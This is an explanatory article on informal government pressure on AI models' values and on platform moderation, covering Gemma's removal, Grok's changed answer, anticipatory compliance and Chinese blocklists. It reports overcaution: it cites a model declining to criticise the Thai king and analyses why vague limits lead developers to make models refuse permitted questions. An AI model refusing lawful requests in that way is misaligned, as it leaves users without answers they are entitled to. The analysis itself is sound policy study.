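# Informal government pressure on the values of AI models

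## What informal government pressure on a model's values is

Informal government pressure on an AI model is an attempt by officials to change what the model says, refuses or recommends without using a binding rule, order or judgment. At a US Senate hearing on 29 October 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee confronted a Google executive, Markham Erickson, with false stories that the company's language model Gemma had produced about her and a conservative activist. Erickson replied that such models "will hallucinate", meaning that they state made-up things as fact. Blackburn answered, "Well, then you need to shut it down" (Lima-Strong, *Transcript*, 2025). Two days later Google withdrew Gemma from AI Studio, the website where the public could try it, although no law, court or regulator had required it to.

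In a letter to Google's chief executive, dated the day after the hearing, Blackburn (2025) described another falsehood. Asked whether anyone had accused her of rape, Gemma had generated a false account of a relationship with a state trooper during a 1987 campaign for the Tennessee state senate (the campaign was in 1998), with links to nonexistent news articles. She gave Google a week to explain how this had happened and what it had done to remove "political or ideological bias" from its models. Google's public explanation did not mention her. In a post quoted in eWeek's *Google Pulls Gemma AI After Defamation Claim*, the company wrote that people who were not developers had been asking Gemma factual questions and that "we never intended this to be a consumer tool". Ars Technica's report, *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator’s complaint*, offered a blunter interpretation,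 that Google "simply can't afford to give lawmakers more ammunition".

The timing makes the senator's influence likely but does not prove it. The free-speech scholar Mchangama, who treats the case as government censorship, says Google acted the day after the hearing, which slightly understates the gap. Google restricted access to Gemma but left the model unchanged, so an official can influence a company's conduct without changing its model. Developers could still reach Gemma through Google's programming interface, as Engadget's *Google removes AI model after it allegedly accused a senator* pointed out, and many already had their own copies. Three weeks later, in a second letter excerpted in her office's *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire* (2025), Blackburn objected that developers had built the same weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, into hundreds of applications outside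 Google's control.

The case also shows why "values" needs a careful definition. A model's values are the stable tendencies in what it says, refuses and recommends, whether its developer chose them or let them stand. The term doesn't imply that the model has inner convictions. Associated Press' *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (2026) describes tests in which Anthropic's model Claude wrote a pamphlet against Donald Trump but declined to write one against the king of Thailand. If that is a stable tendency, it is a value in this sense, even if nobody at Anthropic ever decided on it. A single invented crime is only a mistake, but a habit of inventing crimes only for conservatives would be a value. Blackburn alleged such a "consistent pattern", citing two people's cases as evidence. Within a page, her letter went from complaining about an error to making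 a demand about the model's tendencies.

### Where a model's behaviour is decided

Blackburn asked Google whether the fault lay in Gemma's training data, its fine-tuning or its behaviour in use. The question was a good one because developers shape a model at several stages, and different people are in charge of each.

A language model first learns from a large body of text that the developer's researchers collect and filter. Much of this text comes from the open web, and Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* traces the left-leaning answers of many chatbots partly to Reddit and Wikipedia. In post-training, developers then shape the model's conduct with examples and ratings. Human raters or other models judge its answers by guidelines that someone at the company wrote.

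Once the model is in service, the company can steer it without further training. The system prompt contains standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message, and product staff can rewrite it in minutes. Output filters are separate programs that check answers and may block them before the user sees them. Lawyers and policy staff usually write the usage policy, which sets out what customers may do with the model. The policy applies directly to customers, but it affects the model only to the extent that the company trains the model or filters its output to match.

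Some developers also publish a behaviour specification, which they call a "model spec" or a "constitution", describing how the model should behave. It is the closest thing to an official statement of the model's values, and it guides the people who do post-training.

The staff who hear from governments seldom do any of this work themselves. Erickson, Google's vice president for government affairs, told the senators that the company's trust and safety teams, which enforce its content rules, are "shielded from political pressure". That protection lasts only as long as the company's leaders want it to. In July 2025 a user of X asked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Grok answered misinformation and disinformation. Musk apologised for the "idiotic response" and promised to fix it in the morning. By the next day Grok's answer was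 low fertility. Brookings attributed Grok's political shift to fine-tuning, a form of post-training, though a few new lines in the system prompt could have changed that one answer just as quickly. No government is known to have asked Musk for the change. But the episode shows how easily one executive's displeasure can change a model's answer, and an official who can influence that executive does not need to understand how the model is trained.

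### From binding law to an unspoken expectation

Governments can reach such people in many ways, which can be ranked by how much of what the government wants is written in a public, binding text.

Binding law is at one end of the range. *How Governments Worldwide Are Shaping What AI Can Say About Politics* (Calvet-Bademunt, 2026) gives the example of California and Hawai‘i, which forbid people to share deceptive AI content about candidates in the months around an election. A company can look up the statute and challenge it in court. A vague law is just as binding but gives the company much less guidance. China requires developers to embed "core socialist values" in their training data, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI*. Because the phrase is vague, developers have to learn from officials, or guess, which answers will offend.

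Official guidance is not legally binding. Australia's AI Ethics Principles, for example, recommend fairness, privacy and accountability, but ignoring them is not in itself illegal. A public demand is more specific because it names a company or an answer. Missouri's attorney general wrote to AI companies about a chatbot ranking that was unfavourable to Trump, called the answer "objectively" wrong and threatened to investigate. The free-speech organisation FIRE notes that no lawsuit followed, but thinks the threat alone put considerable pressure on the company to revise its outputs.

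A private request is a demand that officials make out of public view. The clearest testimony about such requests comes from social media. At the hearing where Blackburn raised Gemma, Neil Potts of Meta said that senior Biden administration officials had pressed the company for months in 2021 to remove certain posts about COVID-19, including humour and satire. He also said that the decisions had been Meta's own.

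The last form of pressure is an expectation that nobody has voiced. There is no letter or witness to prove it, so any example is tentative. One possible example is Claude's refusal to criticise the Thai king. Thailand punishes insults to its monarch, and a developer might well prefer to avoid the subject. But nobody has shown that Thai officials asked for the refusal or that Anthropic had them in mind, and it may come entirely from the text Claude was trained on.

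Informal pressure begins with official guidance, which is not binding. The boundary with formal rules is unclear, because a vague law is formal but companies may learn much of what it requires through phone calls and hints. At the other extreme, a company acts on its own guess about what officials want. "Pressure" may not be the right word for this, since no official has attempted anything. It is anticipatory compliance, which has its own causes. Government purchasing is also hard to classify. Trump's July 2025 order on "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" makes freedom from "top-down ideological bias" a condition of federal contracts. The order binds the agencies that buy models, but a developer can decline the terms and lose the sale, so for developers it works as an inducement.

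The scale also does not measure how strong the pressure is. A private remark from an official whose approval a company needs for a merger may influence the company more than a statute with a small fine.

Americans call the middle of this range "jawboning", meaning informal pressure by officials on a private company, especially over speech. The term's scope varies. Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Endorse Transparency on Government Communications* (2025) applies it to any informal government pressure to limit or remove content. The Global Network Initiative's *Diffuse and Informal Interventions in AI Development* reserves it for officials who threaten regulation, or withhold benefits, to coerce a company into changing its models. The wider sense, which runs from persuasion to threat, is more useful because a company often cannot tell at the time which one it is facing. It also leaves open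 whether a given instance was wrong. Blackburn had a real grievance, since Google's model had accused her of a crime, and most people in her position would ask the company to stop it. But she also sat on the committee that oversees Google's industry. She told Google to shut the model down at a hearing that had been called to condemn jawboning. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on October 29th* (2025) gives the hearing's title as "Shut Your App: How Uncle Sam Jawboned Big Tech Into Silencing Americans, Part II".

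### The Global Network Initiative's taxonomy

The Global Network Initiative, whose members include technology companies, academics and civil society groups, has made the fullest attempt to classify government interventions in AI. Its policy brief sorts them into five types: "hard" governance through binding measures; "soft" governance through standards and guidelines; investment; procurement and use; and the rest, which it calls "diffuse and informal". It also divides each type by the stage at which a government may intervene: infrastructure (chips, data centres, energy), development or deployment.

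The diffuse and informal category covers two kinds of government action. The first is policy that is not about AI but is likely to affect it, such as energy policy or spending on education. The second is action aimed at AI that is "more informal and often less-transparent": commercial diplomacy on behalf of domestic firms, the "revolving door" through which people move between government and industry, and jawboning. Only the second kind bears on a model's values, since a policy that lowers electricity prices may affect whether a company can train a model but has little effect on what the model says about, for example, the president.

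The brief's examples are usefully varied. At the infrastructure stage, Chinese officials pressed local companies to buy Chinese chips. At the development stage, the Biden administration secured voluntary safety commitments from AI companies, and the British government got them to agree to let its AI Safety Institute test models before release. At the deployment stage, the brief lists the Missouri threat and a letter from members of Congress to xAI about antisemitic and violent posts by Grok. Many people who dislike one of these examples will approve of another. In all of them, officials use much the same method of asking for something that no rule compels.

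The brief's category is narrower than informal pressure as defined above, because the brief classes guidance as "soft" governance and treats purchasing as a separate type. These distinctions suit a list of policy instruments, but they are less clear from inside a company, because the same government may issue the guidance, hold the contract and write the letter, and the company will consider all three together.

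### Two kinds of state influence that are not pressure

A government can also affect a model without contacting its developer. New York University researchers and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2026 that state control of the media can leave detectable traces in what models say. According to NYU News' *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say* (2026), their six studies show that state-coordinated media in the training data influences answers about politics, especially in the country's own language. A ministry spreads its version of events across the web, and a developer on another continent collects that text as training data. The model learns the ministry's version, and the developer does not correct it.

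A government may also run a chatbot itself. Singapore's Virtual Intelligent Chat Assistant answers questions about public services. If it describes a housing policy favourably, the state is speaking for itself and has not overridden a private company's judgment.

People confuse state influence on training data and state ownership with informal pressure because all three can produce the same outputs. A chatbot may describe a ruler gently because it was trained on newspapers the ruler controls, because the ruler owns it, or because an official telephoned the company that made it and asked for gentler answers. Each cause needs a different remedy. For example, selecting training text more carefully would reduce the newspapers' influence but wouldn't stop officials from pressuring the company.

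### Why the channel is hidden

A developer's behaviour specification can describe a model accurately without revealing whether government pressure shaped it. Suppose one contains the line "The model does not rank politicians by character." Outsiders can test whether the model obeys the line, but they can't tell from the wording why the developer included it. The wording would be the same whether researchers found such rankings unreliable, customers complained, or an attorney general wrote a letter. The company has no general duty to disclose the meetings and correspondence that would show the reason.

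In 2026 the Oversight Board, which Meta created and funds to advise on hard decisions about content, sent freedom of information requests to 16 agencies in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom. The Board asked whether the agencies had sought users' prompts or models' replies, and whether they had asked companies to make a model produce or withhold particular information, or promote or avoid particular opinions. Asare-Kyei (2026), a member of the Board, reports in *Government Influence on AI Chatbots is a Black Box. That Must Change* that 15 agencies replied formally but none supplied what the Board wanted.

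Twelve of the agencies said that they held no such information or had no relevant policy. This may be true, since an agency that had never contacted an AI company would give the same answer. Two replies are harder to explain that way. London's Metropolitan Police would neither confirm nor deny holding most of the information. India's Election Commission cited commercial confidence and trade secrets, which suggests that it held something relevant, though officials do cite exemptions out of habit. The Board chose its countries partly for their workable information laws and did not include the United States, where Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters.

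According to Asare-Kyei, the companies' own reports contain almost nothing about the substance of their dealings with governments. Companies evidently do receive some demands, however. *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026) reports that members of the Global Network Initiative met to discuss, among other things, the difficulties companies face when governments want AI content or functions restricted.

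Asking the model doesn't help either. Chatbots often give confident reasons for refusing a request, but the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* warns that these reasons don't reliably explain the model's behaviour. Claude can't report why Anthropic trained it to decline a request, just as a new employee can't report what the directors said before they wrote the staff handbook.

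## Why companies comply before they are told to

Complying early often pays, so a company may do it without fear or sympathy, though either may play a part. A company that cares only about money will change its conduct unasked when doing so reduces its expected penalty by more than the change costs. This condition is (p − q) × L > C, where p is the chance of the penalty if the company carries on as before, q is the chance if it changes, L is the size of the penalty and C is the cost of the change.

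Suppose a developer holds a $200 million government contract. Its staff in the capital estimate a 5% chance of losing it because officials dislike how the model talks about the president. They think training the model to decline questions about him would cut the chance to 2%, reducing the expected loss from $10 million to $4 million. If the training and the annoyed customers cost $1 million, the company comes out an expected $5 million ahead. Even a reduction of half a percentage point would cover that cost. Officials don't have to say anything, or even know that the company made this calculation.

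The figures are invented, and no company can measure political risk to the nearest percentage point. The answer also depends on what counts as the loss. If only a tenth of the contract's value would be profit, the benefit shrinks to $600,000 and the change no longer pays. L is much larger if the official can also hurt the rest of the business. *Jawboning Little Tech*, from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues that start-ups are the most exposed, because an enforcement action or the loss of banking services could finish them, so a "suggestion" may amount to an order. The firm invests in start-ups and has an interest in making this argument. But small companies also attract less official attention, which reduces their risk.

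### Why vague limits make companies cautious

Unlike the company in the contract example, a company often has to guess what would satisfy the government. Suppose it can choose among five levels of strictness in how its model treats a head of state. At level 1 the model declines only to write insults, and at level 5 it declines to discuss the person at all. Officials will punish any company that is less strict than some limit, but they haven't announced the limit, and the company thinks it is equally likely to be any of the five levels. The company counts a breach as a loss of 10, and each level of strictness as a loss of 1 because users don't get answers they wanted.

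At level 3 the company is safe if the limit is 1, 2 or 3 and in breach if it is 4 or 5. It therefore faces a 40% chance of losing 10, which is an expected penalty of 4, and pays 3 for its strictness, making 7 in all. The other levels work the same way:

| Strictness | Chance of breach | Expected penalty | Cost of strictness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 80% | 8 | 1 | 9 |
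| 2 | 60% | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 40% | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 20% | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 0% | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The company's expected cost at strictness s is 10 − s, so it chooses level 5, at a cost of 5. If officials had announced a limit of 3, the company would have stopped at level 3, at a cost of 3. The two extra levels remove answers that officials would have tolerated.

This result assumes that officials catch every breach and punish a small one as heavily as a large one, that the company cares only about its average cost, and that every level of strictness costs the same. Each extra level saves 2 in expected penalties, a fifth of 10, and costs 1. If the penalty were only 4, each level would save 0.8, and the company would choose no strictness at all. It would do the same if the penalty stayed at 10 but each level drove away users worth 3. In both cases the company would have obeyed an announced limit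 of 3, because obeying would have cost 3 rather than a penalty of 4 in the first case, and 9 rather than 10 in the second. A vague limit therefore makes a company do too much when the penalty is large compared with the cost of complying, but can lead it to do nothing when the penalty is smaller or complying costs more.

The company jumps from one extreme to the other because each level adds the same cost. If the first three levels cost 1 each and the last two cost 3 each, the company stops at level 3. Costs might rise this way because users tolerate a model that won't write insults but not one that won't report the news.

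### Collateral censorship

A company has even less to lose from being strict when the speech it suppresses is someone else's. In what lawyers call collateral censorship, an intermediary suppresses lawful speech because it would bear the penalty for unlawful speech. Any liability for speech silences some people. Building on a 1999 article by the legal scholar Jack Balkin, Wu (2011) argues in *Collateral Censorship and the Limits of Intermediary Immunity* that collateral censorship is worse than ordinary self-censorship because the intermediary suppresses more than the original speaker would.

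Someone who posts a true accusation of fraud on a financial message board knows what the evidence is and may want to warn others, build a reputation or get revenge. The board's operator has none of those motives and, with thousands of other posts to deal with, can't easily check the facts. It earns advertising money from the posts as a whole and loses almost nothing by deleting one. If both face the same liability, the poster may well stand by the accusation while the operator removes it. Wu adds that making the operator liable only after a complaint doesn't solve the problem, because anyone who dislikes a true statement can complain.

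Some advocates of liability reply that an operator who deletes too much will lose customers. That risk, the high cost of strictness in the example above, does restrain companies. But users often have nowhere better to go, and they won't leave over a deleted post they never knew about.

The theory applies less clearly to AI developers. Wu excludes companies that act as speakers themselves, and a developer's model composes its own answers, whereas a message board only carries other people's posts. But his argument rests on the company's incentives, and a developer has little at stake in any one answer. A subscriber who is refused a joke about a minister will probably keep the subscription for other uses, such as help with spreadsheets. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, treat developers as a new kind of intermediary and expect them to refuse too much for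 this reason. They also point out that outsiders can find and count deleted posts, but only the user who receives a refusal sees it. Excess caution in a model is therefore less likely to embarrass its developer.

### Regulation by raised eyebrow

A regulator that controls something companies need can influence them without making a rule. In American broadcasting, lawyers call this regulation by "raised eyebrow". Radio and television stations need a licence from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), and to renew it they must show the commission that they have served the public interest. That standard is vague, and a station that fails it loses its business. The commission seldom has to impose this penalty. If a station is worth $200 million, a commissioner's remark that raises its risk of losing the licence by half a percentage point has an expected cost of $1 million, enough to pay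 for many changes to its schedule.

The best-known example is the "family viewing" policy of the mid-1970s. *It's All In the Family* reproduces the text of the policy, under which the broadcasters' trade association kept programmes unsuitable for a family audience out of the first hour of evening network entertainment and the hour before it. Formally, the industry had regulated itself. Writers and producers sued, and in *Writers Guild of America, West, Inc. v. FCC* (1976) a federal court in California found that the FCC had pressed the networks into a policy "they did not wish to adopt" and had denied the public the notice and hearing that a formal rule would have required. An appeals court vacated the judgment in 1979, holding that the complaint against the FCC should have gone to the FCC first, so the ruling is not settled law.

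The networks didn't adopt the family hour purely in anticipation of pressure, because the FCC had already made its wishes known. But when pressure produces a policy, companies also learn what to expect. A network that has seen the commission take an interest in violence at eight o'clock doesn't need further prompting to drop a violent script.

### Chinese companies that wrote their own blocklists

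Chinese internet companies provide the most detailed record of firms working out for themselves what officials want. Their general duty to censor is binding but vague. A 2010 government policy document, for example, prohibited "disrupting social order and stability" without defining it. Officials also sent orders about particular events, but China Books Review's *Censors Life* (2026) explains that there was no central list of forbidden words. Each company compiled its own, and risked a fine, suspension or closure if it left something out.

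Researchers have been able to read some of these lists because companies stored them inside their apps. In *Every Rose Has Its Thorn*, Knockel, Crete-Nishihata and colleagues reverse-engineered the apps of four video-streaming platforms in 2015 and assembled 42 lists containing 17,547 different keywords. The longest list, from YY, had more than 13,000 entries, while a competitor, GuaGua, had a list of 58. The researchers also compared the lists with others from three chat programs, measuring what share of each pair's combined keywords appeared in both lists. They found very little similarity except within the same company.

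That measure makes a short list look unlike a long one even when the long one contains it, so the researchers also checked what share of each list appeared in the other. They found only one close match between companies. GuaGua's list was nearly a copy of one from about 2004 that belonged to Sina, a larger internet company. GuaGua's founders had worked at Sina and had probably brought the list with them.

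Two companies may block different words under the same policy, because they censor the same subject but think of different spellings. All four platforms blocked terms connected with the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong, the names of Communist Party officials and sexual content.

*Measuring Decentralization of Chinese Keyword Censorship via Mobile Games* (Knockel, Ruan and Crete-Nishihata, 2017) tested several explanations of who decides which words games censor, using 132 keyword lists found in 113 of the 836 games searched. If local officials dictated the words, games from the same city should have had similar lists. If officials gave instructions by type of game, the lists should have matched by genre. Neither pattern appeared, with correlations of about −0.01. Lists were more alike when games had the same publisher (0.15) or developer (0.17). Games approved at about the same time also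 had more similar lists (0.16), which suggested that regulators' demands changed over time. In a second sample of 574 games, however, that correlation disappeared, while those for publisher and developer rose to 0.21 and 0.23.

These correlations are strong evidence against a central list, but they leave most of the variation unexplained, and a developer may reuse an old blocklist without exercising any judgment. According to Citizen Lab's *Keyword Censorship in Chinese Mobile Games* (2017), game companies also had to submit their blocklists to regulators, so officials could see the differences and apparently tolerated them.

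Officials have a good reason not to give companies a list of forbidden content. Batke and Edelson argue in *Service-Level Censorship* that a company could treat anything missing from an official list as permitted, even content it had recognized as a problem. Without a list, a company unsure of what is forbidden may censor anything that might be. The five levels follow this logic, which depends on a credible threat of detection. In 2020 China's internet regulator hired a research institute to build a system that would post forbidden material on commercial platforms and test how they reacted.

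Chinese companies don't always choose the strictest level of censorship. A former employee of Weibo, a microblogging site owned by Sina, gave the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ) several hundred pages of instructions to the site's censors from 2011 to 2014, which Sina declined to verify. They include direct orders passed on from officials and vaguer ones that a Sina employee brought back from government meetings. In January 2013, Weibo users were protesting over a newspaper editorial that propaganda officials had allegedly rewritten. CPJ's *The business of censorship* (2016) recounts that managers told the censors to hide extreme posts, but added "Do not overkill" and told them not to be stricter than Tencent, Weibo's main competitor. But during an attack on a police station in Xinjiang in 2011, the instruction was to censor posts about ethnic policy "resolutely".

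*The limits of commercialized censorship in China* (Miller, 2018) used annotated documents leaked from Sina Weibo to show that the company disobeyed 16% of government directives. Miller attributes this to Weibo's worry about censoring more strictly than Tencent. He argues that criticism survives on Chinese platforms because the company and the state wanted different things, whereas other scholars had attributed it to deliberate government strategy or a lack of capacity to remove it. The figure comes from one company with a strong competitor, so it is weak evidence about firms whose users have no alternative. But Weibo sometimes put its users first even though it faced harsher penalties than an American AI developer is likely to face.

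### Telling compliance from a company's own preferences

Anticipatory compliance leaves no letter from an official, so a sceptic can always reply that the company followed its own views or gave customers what they wanted. Companies do sometimes act for their own reasons. Three of the four video platforms blocked references to competing services, and YY added the address of a competitor, bobo.com, to its blocklist in February 2015. It would therefore be wrong to attribute every entry on that list to the state.

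Internal messages are the best evidence of why a company complied, because they can record the reason at the time of the decision. The Weibo instructions about the Xinjiang attack included the warning "The police are watching. Everyone, be careful." Outsiders rarely see such messages unless an employee leaks them or a legislature demands them, as later happened with Facebook and YouTube. Employees may also cite the government in these messages to win an argument for something they wanted anyway.

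Timing can help identify government pressure when a change closely follows an official's action and nothing else explains it. On 23 April 2015, YY began blocking the titles of Chinese Christian songs, and it stopped a week later. Customer demand is an unlikely reason for such a short block. Knockel and colleagues suggest that YY was responding to controversy over the demolition of churches, but they found no order to block the titles. Timing can also mislead, because an event in the news changes what users say as well as what officials worry about.

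Comparing places with and without the threat often makes a company's reasons for complying clearer. The Japanese chat app LINE filtered keywords only for accounts registered to phone numbers in mainland China. The company's software and presumably its views were the same elsewhere, which suggests that it filtered messages because Chinese officials could punish it. Demand from Chinese customers is a less likely explanation, since people seldom ask an app to block their own messages.

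A model that refuses the same question in every country may still reflect pressure from one of them, which complicates any statistical test of influence. In 2022, according to Batke and Edelson, Microsoft's search engine Bing withheld suggestions that the Chinese government considered sensitive from users in the United States and Canada as well as in China. A company may apply one government's limits everywhere because a single system is cheaper to run, or because nobody thought to switch the filter off.

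A company may also have more than one motive for complying. In the formula at the start of this section, C, the cost of changing, reflects both the company's own views and its customers' wishes. A developer that already half wanted its model to avoid jokes about kings gives up very little by training it to do so, and even a slight threat may be enough to persuade it. Because fear and conviction both contribute to such a decision, asking which one caused it is less useful than asking whether the company would have made the same change, at the same time, without the threat.

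## What government pressure did to social media moderation

Facebook executives' messages to one another give outsiders evidence about whether the company would have changed its rules on COVID-19 posts without the threat. Much of this evidence comes from an inquiry led by Jim Jordan, a Republican congressman who set out to show that the Biden administration had censored Americans through technology companies. His House Judiciary Committee issued dozens of subpoenas and obtained tens of thousands of documents. Meta, Facebook's owner, handed over some of its internal messages only after Jordan scheduled a vote in July 2023 on holding its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in contempt of Congress. The committee's majority chose which messages to publish, and was less likely to include those in which someone at Facebook ignored the White House.

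### The White House and Facebook in 2021

On the third day of Biden's presidency, the White House emailed Twitter to demand that it remove a tweet by Robert F. Kennedy Jr. "ASAP", and asked it to watch for similar ones. Much of the pressure on Facebook came from two officials. Robert Flaherty, the White House's director of digital strategy, wrote to the company's policy staff about posts that discouraged vaccination, and the House Judiciary Committee (2024) described his role as central. Andy Slavitt, an adviser on the pandemic, dealt with Nick Clegg, who ran Facebook's global affairs. Neither official regulated Facebook, but both worked for a president who could ask Congress for new laws and whose appointees ran federal agencies.

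Officials' messages to platforms were insistent but seldom named a penalty. Volokh (2025), a law professor, quoted several in written testimony to the Senate. Officials told platforms that they were "considering our options on what to do" and that the concern reached the highest levels of the White House. One remarked that removing bad information was an easy way to make "people like me" think a platform was taking action. Biden's staff were more specific in public. In July 2021, four days after Biden said of the platforms, "They're killing people", his communications director said the White House was reviewing whether the law should hold them liable for what users posted. An appeals court found that officials had probably coerced the platforms. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in 2024 because the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue. Volokh acknowledges that the Court also doubted some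 of the facts the lower court had relied on.

Facebook also needed the White House's help to keep moving Europeans' data across the Atlantic. A European court had put those transfers at risk in 2020 by ruling that American law did not protect the data well enough from surveillance. Justice Alito (2024), dissenting in *Murthy v. Missouri*, argued that Facebook relied on the White House to negotiate a solution. The blog emptywheel (2024) objects that the dispute was about the government's own surveillance interests. If so, the government wanted a deal for itself and could hardly have threatened to abandon the talks. That is a fair point about what the White House would have done, but Facebook's own executives connected the data dispute to their quarrel with the White House, whether or not any official did. In July 2021 Clegg warned colleagues against a long quarrel, given the "bigger fish we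 have to fry with the Administration", and mentioned data flows as an example.

Facebook still refused many requests. In April 2021, Clegg told colleagues in an email that Slavitt was "outraged" that the company had left up a joke suggesting that vaccinated people would one day see television advertisements offering them compensation. Clegg told Slavitt that removing it would intrude on the traditional boundaries of free expression. The same month, Facebook declined to remove a video in which the Fox News presenter Tucker Carlson questioned the vaccines, and told Flaherty that it was limiting the video's spread instead. Facebook often made this compromise. Demoting a post gave officials part of what they wanted, and the person who posted it might never find out.

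By August the company was conceding more. According to an internal message from that month, Facebook's leaders had asked the misinformation team for ways to be "more aggressive" because of continued criticism from the administration. Later that month Facebook announced that it had removed more than three dozen pages, groups and accounts linked to twelve people whom campaigners blamed for much of the false information about vaccines. This is about as close as the record comes to showing that government pressure changed the company's moderation. The House Judiciary Committee's *Weaponization Committee Exposes the Biden White House Censorship Regime in New Report* (2024) goes further and contends that Facebook, YouTube and Amazon all changed their moderation policies by the end of 2021 in response to the administration's criticism. But COVID-19 deaths were rising again that August, and journalists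 and campaigners were making the same complaints about Facebook, so the White House may not have been the only reason.

The evidence that government pressure changed moderation is weaker for the "lab leak" theory, that the virus escaped from a Chinese laboratory. Facebook began removing claims that COVID-19 was man-made in February 2021 and stopped in May. On 16 July, the day Biden accused platforms like Facebook of killing people, Zuckerberg asked senior colleagues whether they could say that the White House had "put pressure on us to censor the lab leak theory". Jordan later read the message at a House of Representatives hearing. Another executive wrote that month that Facebook had adopted the rule under pressure "from the administration and others to do more". Both messages show what Facebook executives believed, or at least what they were prepared to tell each other. But Zuckerberg was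 looking for a reply to Biden's accusation. Facebook had adopted the rule within three weeks of Biden taking office, and neither message names an official who asked for it.

Three years later, in a letter to Jordan dated 26 August 2024, Zuckerberg wrote that officials had "repeatedly pressured our teams for months" and that the decisions had been Meta's, according to the passage quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Zuckerberg Says White House ‘Pressured’ Meta to Pull Covid Posts* (2024). Neil Potts later made the same two points in Senate testimony. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported that Zuckerberg also called the pressure wrong and regretted that the company had not been more outspoken about it. The White House replied that it had encouraged responsible action to protect public health, according to The Hill's *House Republicans take victory lap over Mark Zuckerberg letter* (2024).

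Zuckerberg had a reason to describe the Biden administration harshly. He was writing to Jordan, who had threatened to hold him in contempt, ten weeks before an election that Jordan's party might win. But his account, including his insistence that Meta made the decisions, fits the messages from 2021.

### How a demand reaches the people who decide

Katie Harbath and Matt Perault worked on Facebook's public policy team for much of the 2010s. In "Jawboned" (2023), an essay for the Knight Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, they write that demands passed between junior staff at least as often as between a senator and Mark Zuckerberg. A congressional aide would talk to a contact at the company, sometimes every day when an issue was in the news. The aide spoke with a senator's authority, and the employee felt much less able to refuse than a chief executive would. Officials also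 told Facebook's staff that hard decisions were easy, and that anyone cleverer or more ethical would see the answer. Such criticism was more persuasive after the 2016 election, when the company was unpopular and wanted people to like it again.

Aides to one senator were unusually frank in telling Harbath that they wanted to stop political campaigns from uploading voter data to Facebook to target advertisements, but knew the Senate would never pass a ban because so many campaigns relied on the practice. They would press the companies instead, hoping that if one gave way, the others would follow. Facebook kept the tool but, like other platforms, sharply reduced the targeting options for political advertisers. Harbath and Perault don't claim that the senator's office caused the reduction, and they admit that it is hard to separate the effect of government threats from that of general public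 anger.

Whether a company met a government demand depended partly on which employees handled it. At Facebook, the department that dealt with governments also wrote the content rules, so the people who would have to face an angry official if the company refused a demand helped decide whether to meet it. Harbath and Perault think senior officials influence policy staff more easily than other employees, and recommend giving safety, product and business teams a larger role in these decisions. They also complain that pressure led executives to make quick decisions about one event at a time, and that officials' demands often contradicted each other.

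But Facebook resisted calls to weaken its encryption for years. It also refused to remove an altered video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House. Pelosi later said that all the company wanted was "their tax cuts and no anti-trust action against them". The refusal on encryption is easier to explain, because a company that offers private messaging loses much more by weakening that privacy than by deleting a few posts.

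Harbath and Perault want these contacts to continue. They credit regular communication after 2016 with reducing foreign interference on the platforms, because each side could tell the other what it knew. They also argue that an official can sometimes talk a company out of a harmful policy that the Constitution prevents the government from banning, and that both sides speak more candidly in private. The first argument is convincing because intelligence agencies know things that companies don't. The second is harder to accept, since it holds only when the official is right, and the Constitution limits officials' power over speech partly because they often aren't. Private talks may well be more candid, but because these were private, the public needed subpoenas to learn what happened in 2021.

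### Pressure from Republicans

Jordan's inquiry put pressure on the companies too. A subpoena forces a company to hand over documents but doesn't let a congressional committee rewrite the company's moderation rules. Companies had to work out for themselves what would satisfy him. Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor, explained in Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* that officials can use embarrassing emails to shame companies into changing their policies, whether or not the officials could win in court.

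Platformer attributes three changes to Republican pressure: Meta stopped fact-checking political speech, X restored the accounts of banned right-wing activists, and YouTube stopped removing false claims of widespread fraud in the 2020 election. X is a poor example, because Elon Musk had bought the company and wanted looser rules himself. The case is stronger for Meta, which announced the end of its American fact-checking programme two weeks before Trump's inauguration in January 2025. When a reporter asked Trump whether Meta was responding to his threats, he answered, "Probably". He couldn't know Meta's reasons, but other companies could read his answer as a warning.

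Google's lawyers replied to Jordan's subpoenas in September 2025 with a letter about YouTube, quoted in Techdirt's *Jim Jordan Celebrates Google Caving To His Pressure* (2025). The lawyers wrote that Biden officials had pressed the company over COVID-19 content that broke none of its rules, while Google "continued to develop and enforce its policies independently". They called it "unacceptable and wrong" for any government to try to dictate moderation. They also said YouTube would let creators return if it had banned them under rules it had since dropped, and would not empower fact-checkers to label or act against videos.

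Mike Masnick, Techdirt's editor, finds Google's letter to Representative Jim Jordan absurd, because the company condemned government interference while giving a congressman what he had demanded. He also reads the letter as an admission that Google had refused the Biden administration's requests. He may be trusting Google too much on this second point. According to Jordan's committee, YouTube showed the White House a draft of a stricter vaccine policy in September 2021 and invited comments before adopting it. Google also had reason to claim independence from any administration. The letter is better evidence of pressure in 2025 than of what happened in 2021, because it contains both Google's reply to Jordan and its concession to him.

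A few weeks later, platforms removed apps and groups that tracked immigration agents. ICEBlock was an iPhone app on which people reported sightings of officers from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). On 2 October 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi said that "we reached out to Apple today demanding they remove the ICEBlock app", and that Apple had done so (Michigan Public, 2025). Apple removed similar apps around the same day, including Eyes Up, which let people share videos of ICE operations. On 12 October the influencer Laura Loomer drew Bondi's attention to a Facebook group called "ICE Sightings – Chicagoland". Two days later Bondi announced that Facebook had removed the group after "outreach" from her department. Calvert (2026) points out that Trump had condemned this kind of pressure in an order on the day he took office.

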